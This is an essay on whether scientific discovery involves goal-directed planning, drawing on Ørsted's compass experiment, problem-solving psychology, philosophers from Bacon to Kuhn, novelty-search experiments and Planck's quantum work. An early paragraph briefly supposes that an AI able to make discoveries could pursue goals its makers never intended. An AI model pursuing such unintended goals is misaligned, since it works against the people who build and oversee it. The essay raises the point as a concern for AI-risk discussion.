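# What the history and psychology of scientific discovery show about goal-directed planning

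## What it means to ask whether discoveries are planned

Scientific discovery means finding out something about the world that nobody knew before. Historians, psychologists and philosophers disagree about how much foresight it involves. Some think a discoverer picks a goal, works out the steps that lead to it and takes them. Others emphasize trained intuition, lucky accidents, new instruments or the gradual work of whole communities. The evidence includes laboratory experiments on reasoning, scientists' notebooks, histories of single inventions and statistics on research funding. The dispute matters in practice because funders who believe discoveries can be planned will ask applicants for plans.

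Whether discoveries are planned also matters to people who study advanced AI. If new science requires choosing each step for where it leads, then an AI system that can make discoveries may also be good at pursuing goals in general, including goals its makers never intended. Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk, debated scientific reasoning with this in mind in a written exchange in late 2021.

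### Ørsted's needle

In the spring of 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted ran an electric current through a wire in front of a class in Copenhagen, and a nearby compass needle moved. The experiment established a link between electricity and magnetism, which many people had looked for. *Hans Christian Ørsted* (2015), in the magazine Physics Today, calls it a "chance observation". The Niels Bohr Institute (2010), at Ørsted's old university, describes it as a test in which Ørsted set out to make a strong electrical force act on a magnet, with the apparatus ready in the hall.

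People have disputed whether Ørsted planned his discovery since he made it in 1820. That year Ludwig Wilhelm Gilbert, who edited the German journal *Annalen der Physik*, wrote that chance had brought Ørsted what everyone else's efforts had not. Ørsted objected. He had believed for years that all natural forces come from one power, had proposed in an 1812 book that somebody test whether electricity acts on a magnet, and had predicted the result to his students before he tried the experiment. But in 1857, six years after Ørsted's death, his former assistant Christopher Hansteen wrote to Michael Faraday that Ørsted had thought of laying the wire parallel to the needle only at the end of a lecture, and was perplexed when the needle swung almost to a right angle.

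A reader who believes Gilbert will probably conclude that discoveries come from giving able people well-stocked laboratories and time to play in them, while one who believes Ørsted will conclude that they come from picking a deep idea and staying with it for eight years. Either lesson could guide how a ministry spends its money, but the facts don't support either very well.

In *Chance in Science*, Kipnis (2005) finds that Ørsted held the general idea for years but did no continuous research on it between 1812 and 1820, when chemistry had most of his attention. He thought of the experiment while preparing the lecture, based on two hunches. He supposed that a wire gives off magnetism only when the current makes it glow, and that the magnetism spreads in all directions, as heat and light do. So he needed a thin platinum wire, a complete circuit to heat it, and a magnetic detector outside the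 circuit. Completing the circuit turned out to be vital, because others had tried an open one and detected nothing.

Both hunches were false. If magnetism streamed straight outward, the best place for the needle would be level with the wire and parallel to it, but the real effect there is zero. Kipnis suspects that Ørsted saw the needle move only because the hot wire had expanded and bowed slightly upward. The movement was feeble, and the audience took little notice. Kipnis counts four things that Ørsted had not tested (the compass's sensitivity, its distance from the wire, its position and the direction of the current). He gives each an even chance of being right, which makes the chance that all four were right one in sixteen. The even chances are his convention, so the figure is very rough. With the needle parallel to the wire, reversing the current would only have turned the needle the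 other way, though Ørsted could not have known that.

Three months later, with a much stronger battery, Ørsted varied one thing after another and found that the magnetic action runs in a circle around the wire. He worked methodically, but he could not have planned the work as a search for a circular force, because nothing he saw in April suggested one. Kipnis therefore applies the word "planning" only to parts of the discovery and does not call the whole planned or accidental.

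Martins, in *Resistance to the Discovery of Electromagnetism*, gives Ørsted more credit than Kipnis does. Ørsted explained in 1830 that so many people had looked in vain for magnetism along the direction of the current that he decided to look for a sideways effect, which Martins considers the reasoning of a competent physicist. But both historians think Ørsted had a hypothesis and that it fell short of what he found in July. Kipnis argues that even if a scientist has a good reason to try an experiment, whether an untested apparatus will work is partly luck.

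### Having a goal, finding a route, keeping to it

Much of the argument about Ørsted comes from using "planned" in several senses. *Goal-directed planning* means choosing present steps because, according to a model of their consequences, they will lead to a chosen end. Having a goal is not enough. Ørsted wanted to connect electricity with magnetism for at least eight years, but for most of that time he didn't know how to do it. He later admitted that the way to do the experiments had not been at all clear to him.

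The *planning horizon* is how far ahead, in steps or in time, someone works out the route to a goal before starting. When Ørsted prepared the lecture, he planned one experiment. Planning far ahead is different from keeping to a route for years, and Ørsted did neither. He dropped the glowing-wire idea within days, once thicker, cooler wires gave a stronger effect.

A person can be devoted to a goal for years while planning only an afternoon ahead, so long devotion doesn't prove that there was a long plan, though biographers often cite it as proof. Long plans don't require long devotion either, since an engineer can lay out fifty steps toward a goal that her manager gave her that morning.

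### Three men and a boat

Psychologists' vocabulary for describing how people work out how to reach a goal comes largely from *Human Problem Solving*, in which Herbert Simon and Allen Newell review their theory as it stood in 1970, after fifteen years of writing computer programs that imitate people solving problems. *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1988) illustrates the theory with a puzzle. Three men, Large (200 pounds), Medium (120) and Small (80), want to cross a river in a boat that carries 200 pounds, and the solver has to work out how to get them all across.

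The *problem space* is the set of states a solver could reach, together with the moves between them. Here, a state is a list of which bank each man and the boat are on. There are sixteen possible lists, but two can never arise because the boat cannot be on one bank while all three men are on the other. The moves are the four legal boatloads: Large, Medium, Small, or Medium with Small.

*Forward search* starts from the present state, tries a move that looks good and continues from the result. A forward searcher might well send Large over first, because he is the hardest to move, and then find that Large can only row back.

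*Means-ends analysis* works backward from the goal. The solver finds the difference between the goal and the current state and picks a move that would reduce it. If something blocks the move, clearing the obstacle becomes the new goal.

VanLehn recorded a nine-year-old, whom he calls Cathy, talking aloud as she solved the puzzle. She sent Medium and Small across. Then she wanted to send Large, hesitated, and saw that she couldn't "because someone has to sail the boat back". So Small brought the boat back and Large crossed, which left Small on the starting bank and the boat on the far one. She got stuck for a moment, then had Medium take the boat back for Small, and the two crossed together. She took about two minutes and used five crossings, the fewest possible. VanLehn reproduces her moves with means-ends analysis and two rules of thumb, which are to get as many men across as possible and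 to get as much weight across as possible.

Cathy was goal-directed throughout but barely looked ahead. When she sent Medium and Small across, she had apparently not noticed that the boat would end up on the wrong side.

An adult who has met a few river puzzles might instead see at once that the lighter men have to ferry the boat. This is *recognition*, which means seeing a promising move immediately because past experience has made its pattern familiar. Psychologists usually explain intuition this way. VanLehn states the hypothesis that expertise lets people "substitute recognition for search".

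VanLehn also describes a man of sixty who treated the same puzzle as arithmetic, reasoning that 400 pounds of men at 200 pounds a trip makes two trips. When the experimenter asked how the boat got back, he supposed there must be a system of ropes. He adopted something like Cathy's problem space only after the experimenter told him to assume that somebody had to row. Planning within his first problem space could not have produced the answer, and some psychologists suspect that flashes of insight are often changes of space like this one. Simon and Newell's theory is weakest here. They concede that it explains behaviour only after someone has specified the problem space, and that they had tested it in detail on just three kinds of task, all highly structured. Much like the man with the ropes, Ørsted's predecessors knew what they wanted but were searching a set of experiments that did not contain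 it.

Even inside a known space, people cannot survey very much. Simon and Newell estimate that a person visits about ten states a minute. In one of their puzzles, the solver replaces letters with digits so that DONALD plus GERALD makes ROBERT, given that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the remaining digits, yet many people finish within ten minutes. They fix the letters in nearly the same order because each solver takes the most constrained column available at the time. Two 5s in the last column make T zero and carry a 1, the carry narrows down the next column, and so on. The sequence looks planned in advance, even though each solver chose only one step at a time.

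### Four questions

Four questions keep these things apart, and they apply equally to a proof, a drug or a flying machine.

1. Who held the goal: a person, a laboratory, a community or a funder?
2. How many steps ahead had they fixed before they began?
3. What changed the plan?
4. What supplied the decisive step: derivation from a theory, recognition, accident or an instrument?

It matters who held the goal because a funder can pursue one for twenty years while none of the researchers plans more than a month ahead. Ørsted held his goal himself, though the hope of connecting the natural powers had been popular since the middle of the eighteenth century. After the compass needle's confusing movement in April, he planned one step, which was to build a bigger battery. The July results showed that both his hunches were wrong.

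Which step was decisive depends on what one counts as the discovery. Ørsted found the movement of the needle through derivation from a false theory and a good deal of luck. He found the circular law mostly through patient variation, helped by the stronger battery. Kipnis thinks Ørsted and Hansteen disagreed because Ørsted was defending the April result, while Hansteen was describing the July one as though it had happened in April.

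### Problems with the evidence

Most evidence about how discoveries happened comes from the discoverers, and their testimony has known faults. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar (1964) answered yes. He meant that scientists misrepresent the thinking behind their work, not that they fake their data. They write as if they had gathered facts without any expectations and only considered what the facts might mean in the discussion section, when an expectation had governed from the start which experiments they did and which observations they thought relevant. Medawar offered no cases and called his account a hypothesis for later speakers to test.

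Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting "Is the scientific paper a fraud?"*, describe nearly the reverse problem. More scientists now state a hypothesis explicitly, but they may have framed it after seeing the results, which makes the research look more direct than it was. Howitt and Wilson grant that there is good reason to tidy the account, since readers seldom want the false starts. But historians can't correct for the bias by assuming that it always runs in one direction.

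Ørsted's announcement of July 1820 fits Medawar's complaint. He wrote that he would omit the ideas that had led him to the discovery and keep to the facts, and this omission exposed him to Gilbert's charge. He published three later accounts, in 1821, 1828 and 1830, when he had that charge to answer. In the 1821 account he cited his earlier book as a prediction of the discovery. But in the book's next sentence he suggests comparing magnetic with non-magnetic needles, and Kipnis concluded from this that Ørsted had been thinking of ordinary static attraction and a quite different experiment.

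Hansteen's account is no more reliable. He wrote 37 years after the event and described a strong battery and a needle swing of nearly ninety degrees, whereas Ørsted reported a weak apparatus and a feeble effect. Ørsted's editor Kirstine Meyer argued that Hansteen was not even in town. Kipnis thinks Hansteen described the classroom demonstration as it was done when he wrote. In the 1960s, textbooks were still printing his version as an eyewitness report.

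None of this requires dishonesty, and scientists also forget much of their own reasoning. Simon and Newell set out their research programme as a strategy of eleven steps, then admitted with unusual frankness that "fifteen years' hindsight makes it easy to write down the strategy in neat form". They thought a version from 1955 would have been much cruder and would probably have lacked some of the last six steps.

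Survivorship bias is another problem, because failed plans leave few traces. Martins describes several from the years before Ørsted's discovery. In 1805 Hachette and Désormes built a battery of 1,480 copper-zinc plates, floated it on water in a small wooden boat and waited for it to turn toward magnetic north like a compass, but it didn't. Ørsted's friend Johann Ritter shared his conviction that the forces of nature are connected, and reported positive results that later physicists rejected. All three men had the same goal as Ørsted, and Hachette and Désormes had much more elaborate equipment.

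Studying only successful discoveries can badly mislead us about whether planning helps. Suppose, in an invented example, that 200 scientists follow long plans and 10 of them make a discovery, while 20 others tinker without a plan and 5 make one. A history of the 15 discoveries will include twice as many planners as tinkerers, although the tinkerers had five times the success rate (25% versus 5%). Calculating those rates requires counting the scientists who failed as well.

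Accidental discoveries also go missing from the historical record. In 1802 Gian Domenico Romagnosi, a jurist in Trento, reported in a local newspaper that he had made a magnetic needle move with a battery. Few scientists read the article, and most who heard of the experiment knew it from a sentence or two in other people's books. Anyone who saw a needle move before 1820 and blamed a draught would have left no record.

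## Philosophers and theorists on whether discovery can be planned

Francis Bacon, René Descartes and Isaac Newton all claimed to have a method for making discoveries. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they meant a step-by-step procedure for generating new truths, and thought that reaching a claim by the right procedure was also the best justification for it. Bacon, for example, told investigators to collect instances of a phenomenon in tables, evaluate the tables and refine the first results with further trials. If such a method worked reliably, people could plan discoveries much as they plan buildings.

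By the middle of the nineteenth century, philosophers were turning to the method of hypothesis, in which a scientist guesses at an explanation and then checks its consequences. This method didn't explain where the guesses come from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the English scholar William Whewell attributed them in 1840 to a "happy thought" that no rule could produce. But he didn't think discovery was mere luck, and compared the accident that sets it off to a spark that discharges a gun "already loaded and pointed".

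### Having an idea and defending it

In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms *context of discovery* and *context of justification* to separate the actual development of a theory from its rational reconstruction (Aufrecht 2010, *Values in Science*). Later philosophers mostly used the terms more simply, to mean thinking of a theory and assessing it.

Ørsted's false hunch about glowing wires belongs to the context of discovery, so it does not weaken the evidence that a current deflects a needle, which belongs to the context of justification. The distinction also helps clarify Medawar's complaint about scientific papers. A paper is a reconstruction of the research, and a reader who takes it for a history will tend to see a plan whether or not there was one.

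Karl Popper drew a stronger conclusion in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He denied that there is any "logical method of having ideas", a phrase quoted by the economist Mabsout. He argued that logic deals with statements and whether they follow from one another, contradict one another or can be tested. Having an idea is a mental event, so psychologists may study its causes, but logicians have nothing to analyse.

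The argument is sound, but it shows only that no rule of logic leads to a new theory, not that new theories arrive at random or that scientists can do nothing to improve their chances of having one. Nobody could have put "think of the circular force" in a plan without already having the idea. But Ørsted could have planned to vary the battery and the position of the wire until he saw a pattern, which is more or less how he found the force.

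For several decades most philosophers of science left discovery to psychologists and sociologists. Norwood Hanson, an exception, argued in the late 1950s that discoverers follow a pattern called *abduction*. A scientist meets a surprising fact, notices that it would be unsurprising if a certain type of hypothesis were true, and so has reason to develop a hypothesis of that type. People do reason this way, but many hypotheses would explain any given surprise, and the pattern begins only after the scientist has thought of one. Hanson explained how someone might choose which idea to pursue but, like Popper, did little to explain where the idea comes from.

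### Simon's reply to Popper

Herbert Simon (1973) opens *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* by remarking that Popper disclaims the subject of his own book's title less than a tenth of the way in. Simon argued instead that discovery is a search through a problem space, guided by heuristics, which are rules of thumb that save effort but can fail. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, he later concluded that if this is right, we don't need a separate theory of scientific discovery.

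In the DONALD plus GERALD puzzle, starting with the most constrained column works better than trying every assignment of digits to letters in turn, and one can explain why without knowing the answer. If some search methods can be better than others in puzzles, the same can be true in science. An account of the better methods would be a logic of discovery in a broad sense, with "logical" meaning "rational".

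Simon concedes a lot to Popper here. A heuristic search may find nothing, or find a plausible law that is wrong, so scientists still have to test any law it finds. Popper denied that any mechanical rule leads from data to a true theory, and Simon doesn't offer one. They disagree partly about the word "logic", but more substantively about whether anyone can give scientists useful advice on where to look, and there Simon has the better case.

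Simon and his colleagues wrote programs, such as BACON and KEKADA, that reproduced known discoveries from data. In *Normative systems of discovery and logic of search*, Zytkow and Simon (1988) thought such programs had made it untenable to exclude discovery from philosophy, because the steps that lead a program to a result also justify that result.

But people chose the programs' data and decided which quantities mattered and what form of law to look for, and in real research those choices can be most of the difficulty. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected in 1985 that a computer could not devise new concepts, only combine those in its programming language. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry responds that by 2000 computational methods had contributed new results to refereed papers in astronomy, cancer research and ecology. This shows that programs can do more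 than repeat old discoveries, but a new result need not involve a new concept. Downes (1990) argues in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* that Simon lacked evidence for his claims about how discovery happens and ignored its social side.

### Blind variation

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that people gain knowledge much as species gain adaptations, by producing variations, testing them and keeping the ones that pass. He called this *blind variation and selective retention*, and the word "blind" has been contentious ever since.

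A variation is blind if whoever produces it does not know beforehand whether it will succeed. It need not be random. A radar beam that sweeps the horizon in a fixed order is blind because the order does not depend on where the ships are.

Scientists' guesses are far from random, as critics of Campbell's theory point out, but the theory is about the uncertainty that remains after scientists have used what they know. Suppose a chemist looking for a drug starts with 10,000 compounds that might work, and her knowledge rules out all but 20. She still has to test those 20 without knowing which of them, if any, will work.

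In a further defense of Campbell, *The Principle of Blind Variation* argues that the knowledge that narrows a search itself came from earlier trial and error, whose results somebody remembered. This may well be true of the whole history of knowledge, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because any well-informed guess now counts as evidence of earlier blind guessing. It also doesn't help much with the question of planning, which concerns what the chemist can foresee today, wherever her foresight came from.

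Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, thinks the argument went unresolved for more than half a century because neither side had defined its terms. He describes each possible idea by three quantities: how likely the person was at the start to have it, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the person knew in advance about its usefulness. Roughly, an idea is "sighted" if the person was likely to have it, it works, and the person knew that it would. Blindness then becomes a matter of degree, which is an improvement.

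Simonton concludes that creativity is inversely related to sightedness. This follows partly from the definitions, since nobody calls an idea original if its author was bound to have it and knew it would work. So the inverse relation can't show how blind working scientists are, and we need cases to find out. Ørsted, for example, knew what kind of experiment to do but not whether his version would work.

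### Stepping stones

Campbell's scientist may not know which variation will reach the goal, but still selects the ones that get closer to it. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, computer scientists then at the University of Central Florida, argue that for ambitious goals this selection is often a mistake.

Lehman and Stanley argue that the intermediate results leading to a distant goal, which they call stepping stones, may look nothing like the goal. Closeness to the goal is the obvious measure of progress, but it can therefore mislead. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you first have to push your fingers further in, a move that a searcher who keeps only what looks like progress will reject. They call an objective *deceptive* when following it steers the search away from the solution,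 and they suspect that more ambitious objectives are more likely to be deceptive.

Their alternative is an algorithm called *novelty search*, which rewards candidates for being different from earlier ones. They tried it on a simulated robot that has to get through a maze in a fixed time. A small neural network steers the robot, using sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal, and the algorithm evolves the network:

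1. Begin with a population of simple networks, 250 of them in the maze experiments.
2. Let each network steer a robot, and record the robot's behaviour, defined as the place where it ends up.
3. Score each network by how isolated its end point is. If μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest end points among the current population and an archive of past ones, the novelty of end point x is ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)], where dist is the squared distance between two points.
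4. If the score is above a threshold, add the end point to the archive, so that the search has a record of where it has been.
5. Let the highest-scoring networks reproduce with small changes, which sometimes add new parts to a network.
6. Stop if a robot has finished within five units of the goal. Otherwise return to step 2.

If k is 2, for instance, a robot in a crowded corner whose nearest neighbours are at squared distances 1 and 3 scores 2. A robot that enters an empty corridor, with neighbours at 40 and 60, scores 50, even if the corridor leads away from the goal.

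Lehman and Stanley compared this with two other versions of the same algorithm, one that rewarded closeness to the goal and one that chose parents at random. Both of their mazes had dead ends that brought a robot near the goal without letting it through, and the hard maze required much longer detours. These are the numbers of runs that produced a successful robot.

| Maze | Rewarding novelty | Rewarding closeness to goal | Random selection |
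|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 trials, against 56,334 for rewarding closeness to the goal. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than choosing parents at random, because the robots got stuck in dead ends. Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that on its most deceptive maze, rewarding closeness failed in all 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48 and a related method, which rewards surprising behaviour, succeeded in 67.

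Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Rewarding distance walked favours robots that fall forward as far as possible, which is a poor start for learning to walk. Novelty search rewards each new way of falling, and once the easy ways run out, staying upright is the next new behaviour. Over 50 runs, robots evolved with novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for robots rewarded for distance.

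The example closest to human creativity is Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures. Visitors picked the computer-generated images that looked interesting, and the program produced variations on them. One line of breeding led to a convincing skull. According to Stanley, the earlier images in that line did not look like skulls, and people had kept them because they were interesting for other reasons.

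In 2011 Stanley and Brian Woolley turned finished Picbreeder images into targets. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper, reports that their evolutionary algorithm rewarded closeness to each target but could not recover the images at their original level of sophistication. Stanley says that a program that judged resemblance better would have done worse, because it would have been stricter with the intermediate images leading to the target.

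The result is striking, but the comparison isn't quite fair to objectives. Woolley and Stanley asked the algorithm to reproduce one particular image, chosen because people had already found it. Picbreeder's visitors only had to find something good, and if they all started again, they probably wouldn't find that skull either. To learn whether objectives hurt, it would help to know how often visitors who set out to breed a skull got one.

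### How far the maze results carry

Novelty search needs a space small enough to exhaust. In an enclosed maze, a robot that keeps finding new places to stop will eventually stop at the goal. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could keep reaching new places by driving away from the maze, and the success rate fell from 39 in 40 to 5 in 100. They point out that rewarding closeness to the goal did no better in the open maze. But the set of experiments a scientist could run is also unbounded, and most of them are new only because nobody has thought them worth running.

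Someone also has to decide what counts as new. Lehman and Stanley described each robot's behaviour by its end point, and the task was to end at the right point. Novelty search still worked when they divided the maze into a two-by-two grid and treated all end points in a square as the same, and also when they recorded 200 positions along the route. But when they described behaviour only by distance from the goal, it solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Robots at opposite ends of the maze could now count as identical, so stepping stones were lumped together with dead ends. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) proposes a method in which novelty emerges from the environment and the objective function without an explicit definition. A designer still has to choose the environment and the objective.

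Objectives also do well in many of these experiments. Rewarding the objective was enough to solve the medium maze in every run, and Lehman and Stanley recommend it for improving an approximate solution that novelty search has found. In *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, another student project, rewarding the objective beat novelty search by a wide margin in every experiment, though the students considered their results inconclusive. Novelty search itself uses the objective in step 6 to determine when to stop. Human discoverers need that check too. Ørsted's goal gave him a reason to go back to a twitch of the needle that meant little to his audience.

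The most important limitation of these experiments for the question of planning is that no robot or algorithm in them plans anything. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that the maze is a metaphor for search, not a path-planning problem. A person with a map of the hard maze would trace a route that leads away from the goal and then back. Rewarding closeness fails because it scores each candidate on its current position, while a planner judges a step by where it leads. Even Cathy, who barely looked ahead, sent Small back across the river once she saw what was blocking her.

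Lehman and Stanley could reply that at the frontier of science nobody has the map. That is often true, and it is the strongest part of their case. But the benefit of abandoning an objective then depends on how good people's partial maps are, which varies between sciences and over time. They warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better", although they end by advising anyone with high goals to "be willing to abandon them".

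### What each theory implies for the four questions

| If this is right | Who held the goal? | How many steps ahead? | What changed the plan? | What supplied the decisive step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper's denial of a logic of discovery | Anyone | No prediction | A failed test | No prediction; a matter for psychology |
| Simon's heuristic search | The solver, who breaks it into subgoals | A few, or more where the problem space is familiar | A move that did not reduce the difference | Derivation or recognition |
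| Campbell's blind variation | Whoever selects among the trials | One trial at a time, in the part that is new | The trials that failed | A variation that nobody could have singled out beforehand |
| Lehman and Stanley's stepping stones | For ambitious discoveries, often nobody until late | One, to the next interesting thing | An unexpected result worth following | Something people had made or found for another purpose |

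Simon and Campbell both expect scientists to plan only a short way ahead, so the length of a plan is weak evidence for either view over the other. But they predict different success rates. If Simon is right, experienced scientists' first attempts should succeed far more often than beginners' first attempts, and the experienced scientists should be able to explain why they chose them. If discovery depends mostly on blind variation, as Campbell argues, even the best scientists should fail often and be poor at telling in advance which of their ideas will succeed.

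Lehman and Stanley's view implies that the people who wanted a discovery first and longest should have little advantage over those who came to it from other work. If someone wrote down a long route to a major discovery at the start and then made the discovery by following it, that would count against Lehman and Stanley, and against Campbell. Simon could accept such a case if the discoverer already knew the problem space well, and it would not affect Popper's argument.

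## Kuhn's normal science and paradigm change

Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist who became a historian, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists do two very different kinds of work, and that only one of them has a goal anyone can describe in advance. By contrast, Popper, Simon and Campbell each offered one account of discovery for all of science. Kuhn's book also brought the term "paradigm" into everyday use.

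### Paradigms and puzzles

A *paradigm*, in the sense most relevant here, is a solved problem that a scientific community accepts as a model for solving others. Students meet these models in textbooks, lectures and laboratory exercises, and learn by practising on them. Kuhn used the word loosely. An early reviewer counted at least 22 senses, according to The New Republic's *What Was the “Paradigm Shift”?*, and Kuhn later suggested *exemplar* for this one. He thought scientists could follow the same exemplar without sharing a list of rules, because they may agree that Newton solved a problem but disagree about which features of his solution made it work.

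*Normal science* is research that solves puzzles within a framework its community accepts. In an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), Kuhn wrote that it made up the overwhelming majority of basic research. A puzzle, for Kuhn, has an assured solution and rules that limit both the acceptable answers and the steps towards them. To solve a jigsaw, for example, you have to use every piece, plain side down, and interlock them without forcing. Pieces taken at random from two boxes may have no solution, so Kuhn would not call them a puzzle. For the same reason, he denied that curing cancer or designing a lasting peace need be a puzzle, however much people want it done.

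A puzzle suits a planner because she knows roughly what the solution will look like and can check whether she has reached it. The community has also specified the problem space for her, the step that Simon and Newell's theory left unexplained. Kuhn's example is Charles-Augustin de Coulomb, who measured the force between electric charges in the 1780s. His theory told him what sort of result to expect, so he could design an apparatus to find it, and several of his contemporaries predicted the answer. Earlier experimenters, who lacked that theory, had measured electrical attraction with pan balances and got results that were neither consistent nor simple.

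Kuhn says that even when researchers can anticipate the outcome of normal research, "the way to achieve that outcome remains very much in doubt". He thinks this doubt attracts people to the work.

### The Moon's orbit

Kuhn's best example of a long-unsolved puzzle is the motion of the Moon. Both the Earth and the Sun pull on it, and astronomers who tried to derive its observed path from Newton's laws had to approximate. For decades their results were wrong. Some proposed that gravity departs from the inverse-square law at short distances, which in Kuhn's view would have defined a new puzzle without solving the old one. The community kept the law, and in 1750, by Kuhn's dating, the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut found how to apply it successfully. Clairaut had himself proposed changing the law, but he accounted for the discrepancy by carrying his approximation further.

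Astronomers shared the goal in this case, and Newton's theory and the observations together defined it. They worked on the problem for more than sixty years after Newton published his laws, but they seem to have planned only the next approximation. Failure nearly led them to change the rules, but they kept the same goal. The decisive step was a derivation that anyone could check against observations.

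Yet the astronomers assumed, without proof, that a solution existed. The same assumption later failed for Mercury, whose orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's law allows, and Einstein had to replace the law to explain it. To the astronomers working on it, the Mercury problem looked much like the Moon problem. So a planner doing normal science can check a solution when she has one, but cannot be sure beforehand that her puzzle is solvable.

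The search for missing chemical elements involved less risk of this kind. Kuhn classes the discovery of neon as normal science because chemists already knew from helium what an inert gas was and which column of the periodic table neon would occupy.

### Anomaly, crisis and revolution

When a scientist doing normal science fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues usually blame the scientist and not the theory. An *anomaly* is a result or puzzle that the paradigm should be able to handle but that the best people in the field cannot resolve. If enough of them lose confidence in the paradigm, the field enters a *crisis*. Scientists then propose competing versions of the paradigm, and the rules loosen. Sometimes a scientist solves the problem within the old paradigm after all. Otherwise the crisis ends in a *scientific revolution*, in which the community replaces the paradigm, wholly or partly, with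 an incompatible one.

Kuhn gives no threshold at which an anomaly should cause alarm, and he defends the omission. Most judgments that a theory has failed turn out to be wrong, so a community that always acted on them would waste its time, but one that never did would have no revolutions. He therefore thinks it useful for scientists to tolerate anomalies to different degrees, which spreads the risk of error across the group.

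Kuhn thought that scientists can't aim at a new paradigm from within the old one, for two reasons. They take their idea of a successful solution from the paradigm they have, so they cannot describe the replacement or say how they would recognize it. They also need to know where the old paradigm fails, and they find that out by working it out in more and more detail. Kuhn shared the physicist David Bohm's discontent with the foundations of quantum theory, but thought that Bohm's exclusive attention to that discontent was almost certain to fail. He said that nobody was likely to resolve the theory's paradoxes without relating them to a concrete technical puzzle.

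The first reason is convincing, and it resembles Popper's point that nobody can plan to have a particular idea. The second is advice about strategy. Popper wanted scientists to look for their theories' weak points all the time, while Kuhn wanted most of them to wait until trouble arrived. Kuhn conceded that there was "not a great deal to choose" between them on this. Someone who looks for weak points is at least planning to find an anomaly.

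### What Planck intended

In 1900 the German physicist Max Planck started a revolution, or perhaps only supplied the means for one. He was studying *black-body radiation*, the radiation inside a closed oven at a steady temperature. Its spectrum, or mixture of wavelengths, depends on the temperature and not on what the walls are made of. *Revisiting the Quantum Discontinuity* (Büttner, Darrigol and colleagues, 2000) describes the ambitious programme that Planck began in 1895. He wanted to show from the theory of electricity and magnetism why heat processes run only one way, so that entropy (roughly, disorder) never decreases. He hoped that the spectrum would follow. His model of the oven contained tiny electric oscillators, or *resonators*, that exchange energy with the radiation.

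Planck soon had to revise his plan. Ludwig Boltzmann pointed out that the equations Planck was using work equally well backwards in time. Planck added an assumption to exclude the unwanted cases, and by 1899 he thought his theory led to a single formula for the spectrum, the one Wilhelm Wien had already proposed. A few months later, precise measurements in the infra-red contradicted Wien's formula, and Planck realized that his theory was compatible with infinitely many others.

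In the autumn of 1900 Planck found a better formula by interpolation. Let S be a resonator's entropy and U its average energy. Wien's formula makes d²S/dU² proportional to −1/U, while the infra-red measurements suggested −1/U². Planck tried an expression proportional to −1/[U(b + U)], where b is fixed for each frequency. This behaves like Wien's version when U is much smaller than b, and like the infra-red one when U is much larger. The resulting formula fitted the data, but Planck had no theory to explain it.

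To derive his formula, Planck turned to a statistical method of Boltzmann's, although he disliked Boltzmann's view that a decrease in entropy is very unlikely but not impossible. Boltzmann had divided the energy of a gas into equal portions, counted the number of ways W to share them out, and related W to entropy, which Planck wrote as S = k ln W. Two resonators, for example, can share three portions in four ways (3 and 0, 2 and 1, 1 and 2, 0 and 3). Boltzmann could let the portions shrink to nothing because their size made no difference to his result for the gas, but Planck had to set each portion equal to hν, the frequency ν multiplied by a new constant h, to get his formula. He presented the derivation on 14 December 1900.

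Historians disagree about what Planck thought he had done. Klein (1961), in *Max Planck and the Beginnings of the Quantum Theory*, dates the first appearance of energy quanta to that lecture. He argued that Planck's theory requires resonators whose energy comes only in whole multiples of hν, whether or not Planck emphasized it. Kuhn disagreed in a 1978 book on black-body theory. He thought that Planck used the energy portions as a counting device, still believed resonators could have any energy, and remained fully classical in his 1906 lectures. A third group, including Allan Needell and Peter Galison, thinks Planck left the question open because he was asking a different one.

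In *Opening up HPS-debates*, Potters sets out the main objection to Kuhn. If Planck had followed Boltzmann as faithfully as Kuhn supposes, he would have reached a different formula, now called the Rayleigh–Jeans law, which gives absurd results at high frequencies. So his derivation was not entirely classical. But we can't infer from this what Planck believed, because his counting formula can be read either as distributing portions of energy among resonators or as sorting resonators into energy ranges of width hν, within which each may have any energy. The third group's view therefore seems the safest.

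Planck wrote near the end of his life that the constant had meant "a much more radical break from classical theory than I had initially suspected". Scientists' late recollections are unreliable, as Ørsted's case showed, but Planck had little reason to invent a story that reduced his own credit. Klein also allowed that someone who has a revolutionary idea may not recognize it as one. Neither side thinks Planck set out to overthrow classical physics, so the historians' dispute matters less for planning than for the history of physics.

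Planck pursued the same goal for five years with a general approach, but he had not worked out the steps. He changed his plan in response to Boltzmann's objection and the infra-red measurements. The decisive step came partly from those measurements and partly from using Boltzmann's method, an exemplar, or model solution, in Kuhn's sense. Planck left the old framework by copying this solution and finding one step he could not copy. He then spent about a decade trying to fit the constant h back into classical theory.

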